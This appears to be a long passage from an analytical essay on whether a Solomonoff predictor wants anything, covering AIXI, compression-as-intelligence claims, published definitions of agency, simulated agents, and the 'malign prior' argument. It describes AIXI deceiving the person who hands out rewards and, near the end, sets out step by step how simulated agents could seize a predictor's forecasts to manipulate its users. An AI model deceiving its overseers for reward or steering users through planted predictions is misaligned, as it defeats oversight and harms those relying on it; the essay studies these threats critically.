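With one turn left, the formula reduces to the bet. The programs that fit "00" have weights 1/4 and 1/8, so betting on 0 scores 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and betting on 1 scores 3 × 1/8 = 3/8. AIXI therefore bets on 1, as before. It can use the weights without first turning them into a forecast, because dividing both scores by the total weight, 3/8, would not change which is larger.

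A two-turn example shows why the maxima and sums alternate. Suppose the payoffs are still 1 and 3, but the bettor gets only one bet, either on the third bit now or on the fourth bit after seeing the third. Betting now is worth 1.00. If the bettor waits, there is a 2/3 chance that the third bit is 0, which leaves only 0000... and makes a bet on 0 certain to win 1. There is a 1/3 chance that the third bit is 1, which leaves only 0011... and makes a bet on 1 certain to win 3. Waiting is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67, so AIXI waits. Fixing the bet on the fourth bit in advance would be worth at most 1.00. The extra 0.67 comes from choosing after seeing the third bit, which the formula represents by putting the later maximum inside the sum over the earlier outcomes. Hutter compares this alternation to how game programs reason about moves and replies.

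In this example, AIXI looks at the third bit because the information leads to a better bet, while the predictor receives it only because it comes next.

A predictor's bets don't affect the bits it receives, a situation Hutter calls passive. A chess move or a medical treatment does change what happens next, and AIXI's formula covers such cases because its programs take the actions as input. The theory is much harder for these cases. A forecaster who makes a mistake still receives the next bit and can learn from it, but the wrong treatment may kill the patient. Hutter wrote in 2009 that the convergence results for AIXI were much weaker than those for prediction, and that no one had yet found a convincing sense in which AIXI is optimal. He traces AIXI to algorithmic information theory and sequential decision theory, which had otherwise been unconnected. The difficulty of joining them is some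 evidence that decision theory is more than a detail added to algorithmic information theory.

AIXI clearly wants something in the sense used here. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who works on the theory, notes that AIXI pursues only its reward signal, which makes it hard to mistake for a friendly system. If a person hands out the rewards, tricking that person is a good action under the formula whenever it leads to more reward. A Solomonoff predictor watching the same events might forecast the trick, but it has no step that would select the trick as an action.

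Someone with a working predictor could describe the rest of an agent in less than a line of mathematics, although running the search over possible actions would be much harder. The predictor's lack of wants is therefore little protection against a user who gives it a goal.

### Is acting well the same as compressing well?

The early publicity for the Hutter Prize contained a much stronger claim for compression. Matt Mahoney, who runs a related benchmark for text compressors, wrote the case for both the prize and the benchmark. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. In *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, Bowery (2006) posted a passage to an online discussion group that went further, claiming Hutter had proved that finding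 a rational agent's optimal behaviour "is equivalent to compressing its observations". On this account, an agent does best by guessing that its environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed so far.

In AIXI's formula, optimal behaviour depends on the rewards and on a search through the available actions, as well as on the observations. Two agents with the same observations will compress them equally well, but they should bet on different bits if one receives the first set of payoffs in the betting example and the other receives the second.

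Relying only on the shortest program that fits isn't optimal either. After "00" on the toy machine, an agent that did this would bet on 0 even if a correct bet on 1 paid a thousand. AIXI averages over all the programs that fit, so it accounts for the unlikely but profitable 1.

David Kinny pointed out in reply to Bowery's post that Hutter's 2000 paper doesn't mention compression. He accepted the weaker claim that an agent that knew the exact probabilities of its observations could use them both to maximise reward and to compress. Mahoney answered that the prize was meant to support language modelling, not AIXI. He regarded AIXI as already proven and had mentioned it to help justify the approach. His answer is a reasonable defence of the prize, but it doesn't establish the claimed equivalence.

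The Hutter Prize organisers now say, more carefully, that compressing well is "closely related to acting intelligently". Their FAQ for the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that sequential decision theory has to be added to a compression model to get optimal actions.

Even the weaker connection is looser than it sounds. Suppose three bettors face payoffs of 1 for a correct 0 and 3 for a correct 1, and the right probability for 0 is 2/3. Each bettor uses a different forecast:

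| Forecast for 0 | Expected log loss, in bits | Bet | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.27 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.67 |

The forecast of 0.10 is terrible for compression but does not change the bet. The forecast of 0.80 uses only 0.07 bits more than the correct one, yet it loses a third of the winnings. An agent has good reason to want an accurate forecast, because it lets the agent choose well whatever the payoffs turn out to be. But better compression helps an agent only if it changes a decision, and log loss does not show which errors affect decisions.

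A more sweeping attack on the idea that intelligence is compression, *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, had appeared by June 2026 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post separates shortening something that already exists, such as a file, from giving a short recipe for something that need not exist yet, such as a program that prints the digits of π. It argues that intelligence often involves deciding what the problem is or inventing a new method, and that compression cannot produce the choice of what to compress. The forum rejected the post under its rule against text produced with a language model. Its author says that AI helped with the framing and polish but that the ideas are human.

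The post's best argument is that AIXI has two components, a predictor and a planner, and that the planner is not a form of compression. The formula shows that this is correct, which is enough to refute the claim that the ideal agent is only a compressor.

The post's other arguments are uneven. One is that compression can't be sufficient for intelligence, because a crystal settles into a structure with a very short description and is not intelligent. But having a short description is different from finding one. A crystal forms the same lattice whatever happens around it, while a Solomonoff predictor adjusts to any data it receives, so the comparison doesn't apply to the predictor. Another argument is that a compressor's output depends only on its input, whereas an intelligent agent contributes something of its own. This treats the compressor's method as fixed but not the agent's. If the agent's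 method is also fixed, its output depends only on its input too, unless it uses chance.

A more useful third example in the post is an agent that reasons about what is in front of it, acts, and then forgets everything, so it never builds up a compressed record of its experience. Such an agent could still choose actions for their results. The predictor compresses but chooses nothing, so the two examples together suggest that compression and wanting can each occur without the other. However, the post is about intelligence, and an extremely intelligent system might want nothing. Apart from its point about AIXI's planner, the post gives little direct support to the argument that the predictor wants nothing.

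### Where the argument is weak

People often shorten the no-wants argument to "it is only Bayes' rule". In that form, it would also imply that people want nothing, which is false, because human brains are only physics and a complete list of their particles' movements would not mention wanting. A contributor to the forum discussion *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* applied this kind of reasoning to AIXI, finding in it "Not a trace of real world volition". That may be true if "volition" means a conscious wish. But AIXI compares actions by the rewards they lead to and takes the best one, and people worried about what it would do don't need to settle whether it is conscious.

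This objection refutes the slogan but not the longer argument, which is that the predictor has no step where payoffs affect its output. We can test for that step by changing the payoffs. If we change what a bettor receives for a correct 1, its bet may change. If we attach the same payoffs to the toy predictor's forecasts, they stay at 2/3. A person passes this test despite being made of particles, and so does AIXI despite being a formula. The predictor fails because it only adds weights and divides, and that description is complete at the level where such a step would have to appear.

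Updating probabilities fully describes only the step that averages the programs' predictions. Some of those programs may simulate creatures that want things. So although the averaging favours no future over another, other parts of the predictor might.

That restriction matters when one program has nearly all the weight. After "001", for example, the toy predictor's forecasts are the output of 0011.... If the surviving program in a larger case contained a planner, the predictor would be passing on outputs that the planner had selected for their results. Bayes' rule would have kept the program only for its past accuracy, so the predictor as a whole still wouldn't want anything in the sense used here, but its forecasts could still harm people. Parts with wants therefore limit what the argument shows about the whole predictor and seriously weaken it as a guarantee of safety.

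Nobody can run the formula for M, so any real predictor will differ from it. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* warns that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, at best, and the same caution applies to M. A practical predictor has to leave out most programs, and the method it uses to choose among them is not part of Bayes' rule. The argument still holds for the ideal predictor, but anyone who applies it to a real system has to show again that the system does not compare outputs.

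Anyone can read gzip's code to check that it has no goals, but a large neural network is not so easy to check. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* describes networks trained to predict as close to black boxes and says that current methods of inspecting them miss most of what goes on inside. It also says that the line between goals and beliefs can be "a bit fragile". AIXI's formula keeps rewards separate from the weights of programs, but behaviour alone may not reveal the difference between goals and beliefs. A bettor who gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and values a correct 1 three times as much as a correct 0 will bet on 1. So will a bettor who gives both bits a probability of 1/2 and values a correct 1 one and a half times as much as a correct 0. Both consider the bet on 1 one and a half times as good as the bet on 0, so we can't tell from this choice alone how much was due to each bettor's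 beliefs and how much to their goals.

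## Does a pure predictor meet the published definitions of an agent?

A Solomonoff predictor is not an agent if an agent has to select its outputs for their expected consequences. There are many other definitions, which might give a different answer. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1995 that the term "agent" "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes this remark because people still disagree.

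We can compare the main definitions by applying them to four systems: the file compressor gzip, a Solomonoff predictor, a chess program that searches through possible moves, and AIXI. The definitions mostly give the same result for every system except the predictor.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that agents differ from other systems in how we explain them. We can take the physical stance and predict a system from its construction and the laws of physics, or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever it believes will satisfy its desires. On this view, we are justified in calling something an agent when the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

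*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a few of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper also considers the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

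gzip is like the stone. "It wants a small file" tells us that the output will probably be short, but only the algorithm tells us which bytes it will contain. The Solomonoff predictor is closer to the thermostat. We could say that it believes some program is producing the data, considers short programs more likely, and wants a low log loss. This would predict every forecast correctly. However, anyone who knew the predictor's beliefs would already know its forecast, because the forecast is one of those beliefs. Adding a desire for accuracy predicts nothing more. With a chess program, knowing what it "believes" about the rules doesn't tell us whether it will try to win or lose.

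Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. They give equal starting probability to two explanations of a system's behaviour. On one, the system is a device that follows some rule from inputs to outputs. On the other, it is an agent that has some goal and usually takes the best action for it. Each explanation is a weighted average, over all the rules or all the goals under consideration. Bayes' rule then gives:

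P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the device rules chose each move from the previous move and the cell in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was nearly 300 million times as likely under the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when it needed only 36, was still classified as an agent.

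For the device side, Orseau and colleagues suggest a version of Solomonoff's own mixture, if we ignore limits on computing power. The mixture includes a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. If this program is 20 bits long, the device explanation always gets at least 2^(-20) times the probability that the agent explanation gets, so the odds in favour of agency could never exceed about a million to one, even for a perfect chess player. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs instead, but this penalises the device explanation for computation that the agent explanation can use without penalty, and almost everything may then look like an agent.

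The same problem with how complexity is counted makes the predictor's case unclear. If the possible goals are all about the data, such as "get more 1s", none of them explains its forecasts, and it is classified as a device. If we add the goal "forecast accurately", the agent explanation fits perfectly. It might also be preferred to the device explanation, because this framework gives agents a Bayesian model of their environment without counting it toward their complexity, while a device has to include the Bayesian calculation in its program. That preference would reflect how the framework counts complexity more than what the predictor is like.

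A contributor to an online forum discussion proposed a simpler test, under which a computation optimises something if the simplest explanation of its behaviour refers to the effects of its outputs. "Deep Blue plays whichever moves lead to a win" is much shorter than a listing of the chess computer's code, so by this test Deep Blue optimises. The contributor accepted that the result depends on what the observer knows, since someone who could work out the moves directly wouldn't need the explanation.

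On this test, the ideal predictor does not optimise. Its forecast for bit b is M(xb)/M(x), which depends only on the data so far and the programs. A forward-looking explanation is that it outputs the forecast with the lowest expected log loss. But calculating that expectation requires probabilities, which are again M(xb)/M(x), so this explanation includes the first and adds a step that doesn't change the forecast. AIXI's formula can't be simplified in this way, because removing the search over consequences would change its actions.

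### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds two faults in the approach of Orseau and colleagues. If a system makes only one choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The approach also looks only at what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might seem to be trying to stop the water.

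"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing outputs, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, it goes left instead. To test whether some output D is a decision with goal U, they require two things:

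1. The policy for D responds when we change how U comes about, even after we cut all of U's effects on other things. This separates goals from means. The mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, but if we cut that link, the mouse no longer adjusts to changes in how its moves affect its position.
2. The response disappears if we cut all of D's effects. A mouse whose moves did nothing would have no reason to adjust them.

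Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, which makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would be connected to an air conditioner. For the same reason, they count the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once training has stopped.

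gzip produces the same file whether someone plans to store it or delete it, so it is not an agent. The chess program is one if it finds out about the change. If checkmate now loses the game and we update the rules it uses in its search, it will play differently. If we don't update them, it will carry on as before, like the thermostat. AIXI can learn about such changes from its observations and rewards.

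The Solomonoff predictor changes its forecasts if we change the source of the data, but it would change them in the same way if they had no effect on anything, so it fails the second condition. Log loss is a harder case because the forecast does affect it. We can test this case by changing the scoring rule and seeing how the forecasts respond.

Suppose the toy machine has printed "00", so that the next bit is 0 with probability 2/3, and the penalty is now the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong bit. Announcing 2/3 has an expected penalty of 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, while announcing 1 has an expected penalty of about 0.33. A score maximiser would therefore switch from 2/3 to 1. The Solomonoff predictor would still announce 2/3, so low log loss is not its goal under this definition.

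One of Kenton and colleagues' own examples seems to conflict with this. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" predictions of the reward each action will bring. Their method classifies the critic's prediction as a decision and its accuracy as a goal. However, they assume that the critic optimises its accuracy score, so a different score would lead to different predictions. This is reasonable for a critic together with the process that trains it, because training adjusts the critic to whatever score the engineers choose, but no such process adjusts the formula for M.

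### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a number. For each level of success a system could reach at a given goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They then take whichever of these policies predicts the system's behaviour best, and the score is how much better it predicts that behaviour than random guessing does.

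Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best policy predicts its moves with an average log probability of -0.50, using natural logarithms, while random guessing gets -0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

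MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect. If a predictor's forecasts don't influence the data, it scores zero for every goal that concerns only the data. But it can score highly for the goal of low log loss, which depends on its forecasts too. Suppose that after "00" it could announce 2/3 or any of nine other probabilities. Only 2/3 has the lowest expected log loss, and the predictor always announces it, so it gets the maximum score for ten options, about 2.30. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise log loss would get the same score, because it would also announce 2/3.

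This maximum is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs if we allow goals like "print exactly this". By that standard, gzip has the goal of producing the exact bytes it outputs. Low log loss is a less artificial goal, but it too depends partly on the forecaster's own output. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues recommend against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

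*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The predictor's scores support the criticism of the measure, because they go from zero to the maximum depending on whether we include its own accuracy. The broader conclusion seems too strong, because changing the scoring rule distinguishes the predictor from a score maximiser however we interpret them.

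Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness without choosing a goal in advance. They compare two ways to produce a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and then picks a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The second picks a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, because earning them usually requires planning.

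They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, because optimal policies tended not to.

For a predictor that can't influence its data, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way. Its forecasts don't change what comes next, and accuracy is only one of many possible rewards, so under a random reward function any forecast is as likely as any other to be the best one. The chess program's moves do affect later positions, and many make sense only as steps towards a distant reward, so its ratio could be far above 1.

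Xu and Rivera also tested LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned versions of it by scoring one random token, ten, or all the tokens in each text. They treated the versions with fewer scored tokens as more like systems with sparse rewards. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart, even on a second set of maths problems. But all the versions were learning to predict text, so the result may show only that different kinds of training affect a model's internal activity differently.

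### Active inference

These definitions all distinguish predicting from acting. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, both are ways of reducing prediction error. If what we sense doesn't match what we expect, we can change our expectations or change the world. For example, a person whose body "expects" to be at 37°C can put on a coat when they feel cold. A Solomonoff predictor already reduces prediction error by changing its expectations, so it may seem to do at least half of what an agent does.

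Levine compares the usual view of agents as utility maximisers with this view of them as active predictors. An active predictor updates its beliefs by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL(q ‖ exact belief) - log2 p(x)

Here x is the latest observation and p(x) is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. The agent's new belief about the state of the world is q, and KL measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Exact updating usually takes too much computation, so a real agent picks the best q from a family of simple beliefs. The Solomonoff predictor updates exactly, so the KL term is zero and the predictor does the first half of active inference perfectly. The remaining term, -log2 p(x), is its log loss.

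The second half requires a way to act and a goal distribution, g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. In Levine's words, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which at each step is:

expected value of -log2 g(x) - expected information about the state of the world

For example, suppose an agent can watch one of two streams. It knows that stream A is all 0s. Stream B is either all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability. The agent prefers 1s, so g gives 0.9 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0. For the first bit, in bits of surprise and information:

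| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, using the agent's forecast | 0 | 1 |
| Expected surprise, using g | 3.32 | 1.74 |
| Expected information | 0 | 1 |
| Expected free energy | 3.32 | 0.74 |

An agent that minimised surprise relative to its own forecast would choose stream A. The standard objection to active inference is that, for the same reason, every creature would go to a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answers are the goal distribution and the information term, and with them the agent chooses stream B.

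A Solomonoff predictor could forecast either stream, but it has no g and no rule for choosing between the streams. "Prediction error" means -log2 p(x) for beliefs and -log2 g(x) for actions, and the predictor has only the first. So we can't conclude that the predictor is an agent just because it and agents both minimise "prediction error".

Levine shows that minimising the part with g is the same as maximising a utility of log g(x). Active inference therefore adds a preference and a search over actions to a predictor, much as AIXI does. The main difference is that AIXI has no separate term for information, so it seeks information only when that should lead to more reward, as when the bettor waited to see the third bit.

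*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines agency more specifically, mainly in terms of curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's next n actions can carry about the state that follows them, so a predictor that takes no actions has no empowerment. Kapelko measures a system's agency by comparing the rewards it appears to pursue with those of an ideal mixture of curiosity and empowerment.

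This definition has problems. The curiosity term is in effect log loss. Kapelko includes it in a total that the system minimises, but also says that a curious agent seeks out situations it predicts badly. AIXI could also score low if its reward were for something narrow, like winning at chess, even though it would still choose every action for its results. Kapelko concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

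The verdicts on the four systems are as follows:

| Definition | gzip | Solomonoff predictor | Chess program | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Device | Depends on the goals allowed and what each side pays for | Agent | Agent |
| Forum proposal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if someone updates its rules | Yes |
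| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero towards its input, maximal towards its own output | Zero towards the data, maximal towards low log loss | High towards winning | High towards reward |
| Xu and Rivera | Neutral | Neutral | Probably high | Probably high |
| Active inference | Crude prediction only | Prediction without action | Acts on a preference, with no information term | Acts on a preference, with no information term |

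### Is low log loss a goal?

The predictor comes closest to being an agent if we count low log loss as its goal. There is some reason to, because M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, and a system that reliably achieves something so difficult can look as if it is trying to. But this bound describes the result of the calculation, not why the system produces it, and a good result alone doesn't show that the system has a goal, since a rock can block a pipe very well without having one.

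Any forecaster minimises its expected log loss just by reporting what it believes, even if its beliefs are absurd. The same report also minimises its expected squared error and many other penalties, so we have no more reason to say that the forecaster wants a low log loss than that it wants a low squared error.

These goals lead to different choices when the best option is unavailable. After "00", the toy predictor gives a 1 a probability of 1/3. Suppose a forecaster with this belief can announce only 0 or 3/4 as the probability of a 1. To minimise log loss, it should announce 3/4, because announcing 0 risks an infinite loss. To minimise squared error, it should announce 0, because the expected error is 0.33, compared with 0.40 for 3/4. A system with either goal could choose between the two, but the predictor's formula gives only 1/3 and does not rank other answers. This seems to be the best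 reason to deny that low log loss is the predictor's goal.

Economists attribute utility functions to people just because their behaviour fits, but the usual justification for this doesn't apply to a Solomonoff predictor. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. One of these conditions is that the person can compare any two gambles. The predictor gives probabilities to outcomes but doesn't prefer any gamble to another.

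Being able to interpret the predictor as if it had preferences shows very little about whether it is an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency by whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem it is solving. Under this definition, we can interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing its surroundings, though the paper acknowledges that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

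Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when experimenters change how their environment works. One can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from such an agent's choices. The theorem shows that a sufficiently adaptable agent needs something like a predictor, not that every predictor is an agent.

Low log loss can be the goal of a person who chooses M for its accuracy, just as a warm room can be the goal of an engineer who designs a thermostat. A training algorithm adjusts a language model's parameters to reduce its log loss, so the loss affects which predictor we get. No such process produces the ideal Solomonoff predictor.

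## Does predicting arbitrary programs mean running agents?

Most published definitions don't count a Solomonoff predictor as an agent, but they apply to the predictor as a whole. Its mixture includes programs that compute agents, and these programs predict well and gain weight when agents produce the data. Some people conclude that predicting humans accurately enough requires running something like humans.

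The ideal predictor, M, includes agents' programs by definition. It includes a program that plays perfect chess, for example, even if the data are rainfall records. An agent's program can affect the forecast only in proportion to the weight it keeps. If a program has a share w of the remaining weight, changing its prediction from 0 to 1 raises the forecast by w, so a program with a millionth of the weight can't move the forecast by more than a millionth.

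### Stones and chess

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The data are the moves of a perfect player. A program could reproduce them by working through every possible game, of which there are 223,317 from a pile of 21. A much simpler program could find the remainder when the number of stones is divided by 4 and remove that many stones. From 21, it takes 1 and leaves 20. If the opponent then takes k stones, the program takes 4 - k, so the pile shrinks by 4 each round until the program takes the last stone. If the pile is already a multiple of 4 on the player's turn, every move loses to good play, and the program only has to copy the player's habit, such as always taking one.

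The program that uses the remainder never compares one move with another, yet it predicts the perfect player without error. M also includes the searching program, but removing it wouldn't change any forecast, because the two programs always agree. So an agent can produce the data even when the forecasts don't depend on any agent-like computation.

Nobody knows a comparable rule for chess. The compact programs that play chess well do so by searching. With no limit on running time, a very short program could play perfectly, since it would need only the rules of the game and an instruction to follow every continuation to its end and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. A table of the best move in every position would need more than 10^40 entries. Some neural networks choose strong moves without looking ahead, as AlphaGo's policy network does in Go, but a program that wrote out such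 a network in full would be so long that it would have a tiny weight in M. A shorter program could rebuild the network by repeating its training, but that program would still contain agent-like computation, because the training favours moves that led to wins.

In a human game, the predictor would rule out a perfect-play program at the player's first mistake. A better candidate might look a few moves ahead and add some habits and random errors, but it would still compare moves by their results.

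None of this proves that predicting chess requires search. Someone may yet find a short rule, and because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, no general procedure can rule one out. As a rule of thumb based on the two games, I think prediction takes agent-like computation when there is no shortcut to predicting an agent's choices, and I would be surprised if there were a shortcut for everything people do.

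### Running an agent and being one

A predictor can run agents without being an agent itself and without any of them controlling its output. The claims that it runs agents, that it is an agent, and that the agents it runs control its output each need separate evidence.

"Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, distinguishes between a language model running an agent and being one. A model that continues a story about a thief has to work out what the thief would do next. The thief wants the jewels, but the model would continue a story about the detective just as readily. Janus calls the model a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics, which produce people's behaviour without sharing their aims.

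*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) builds on two similar accounts. Jacob Andreas argued in "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022) that language models learn to predict agents because people wrote the text they learn from. Murray Shanahan and colleagues added in 2023 that a model plays a weighted combination of all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than a single character.

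M combines the predictions of programs that fit the data so far. Suppose two programs still fit the record of a chess game. One simulates a cautious player and has 3/4 of the weight, and the other simulates a reckless player and has 1/4. The cautious player would castle now and the reckless one would sacrifice a knight, so the predictor gives castling a probability of 3/4, a number neither player chose. But if the game continues and only the reckless player's program still fits the record, every forecast will be the move that player chooses.

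### Why simulated agents make mistakes

One way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict what a capable agent would do next, and then take that action. Douglas and colleagues show that this can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

In one of their examples, an expert trader always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. The predictor sees the trades and the profits but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert buys half the time and always makes a profit. If it then trades by sampling from its own predictions, it buys or sells at random, treats its choice as evidence of where the stock is heading, and forecasts a profit, but it makes one only half the time. The researchers call this an auto-suggestive delusion, a term from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues. A language model may do something similar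 when it guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and then treats its own guess as evidence about the author.

The other failure concerns the agent's own later moves. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win a reward. A heart in the first round wins it half the time, whatever comes later, and any other sequence wins nothing. The best plan is three diamonds. But suppose the predictor has learned from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, against half of those who start with a heart, so only 1/3 of the winners started with a diamond. A predictor asked for a winning game will therefore start with a heart 2/3 of the time, because it predicts that the later picks will be random too.

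Training the predictor on its own winning games corrects this. The figures follow from the rules of the game:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor asked for a winning game | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the best possible policy, provided the original players tried every action at least sometimes. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, using a network of 2.68 million parameters that had seen all 255,168 possible games. Asked for wins against a random opponent, the network scored 0.71 out of 1 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. But their measure of the mismatch between the network's predictions and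 its play did not fall steadily, which the theory guarantees only in the limit.

The experiments used small networks and toy games, and language-model assistants were already being trained further on their own outputs when the paper appeared. Its results apply best to predictors without such training, such as the Solomonoff predictor. Anyone who used M's forecasts as a plan would get an imitation of an agent, including the mistakes M predicts that agent would make. Whether retraining gives the predictor itself a goal is a separate question.

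### The malign prior argument

So far the simulated agents have done nothing about being simulated. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some of them might try to take control of M's forecasts. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes.
2. In some of those universes, intelligent agents evolve and spread.
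3. The agents discover that their universe has simple laws. They conclude that it corresponds to a short program, so what they do affects M.
4. Somebody in another universe may use M to make important decisions. The agents work out what data that person will have, and arrange for their own program to print the same data.
5. Their program keeps its weight while its predictions are right. At an important moment, they make it print something that will lead the user to do what they want.

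For example, one program in M simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. That program is too long to matter, but agents in a simpler universe could look for places that a shorter program might read.

The shortest way to predict someone's typing might be to simulate another universe, absurd as that may seem. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one command to run it. Similarly, a short program might produce our data by running some other system, and agents in that system could interfere.

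Someone who takes in 10 million bits a second for 80 years receives about 10^16 bits, while the Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so a program that listed the state of every particle on Earth would be far longer than the data it had to predict. A competing program that starts from simple laws, simulates the whole universe and then picks out one person could be much shorter. But picking out the person also takes bits, and agents in another universe might have an advantage at this step.

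Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu's rough estimate is 16 bytes, rounded up from about 4 for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid, and 2 for where to read the output. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is using M, with a particular universal machine, for an important decision.

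The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest. Some patterns of 10 cells grow forever, but that is far from showing that such a small pattern can produce intelligent life. The comparison with a million bytes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents need a shorter program than the best faithful one, and the size of their universe is only part of their program's length. Xu admits that the reasoning may be partly circular.

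In Xu's argument, the agents also gain weight by being selective. They can't imitate every possible user, so they have to divide their efforts. They can ignore any user whose universal machine needs a long program to describe the agents' universe, which Xu guesses would leave between one user in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, perhaps 999 in every 1,000. This concentrates their efforts on the remaining targets by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. A faithful program doesn't get this advantage unless it has its own short way to pick out important decisions.

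### Could the agents do it?

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign must be longer than one that stays honest, because it has to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the switch comes from the agents' own reasoning and doesn't have to be written into the program, just as a chess program can sacrifice its queen on move 30 without containing an instruction to do so. This reply seems right, although the program needs extra bits to specify any part of the agents' behaviour that their universe leaves to chance. If only one such civilisation in a thousand would attempt the switch, that adds about 10 bits.

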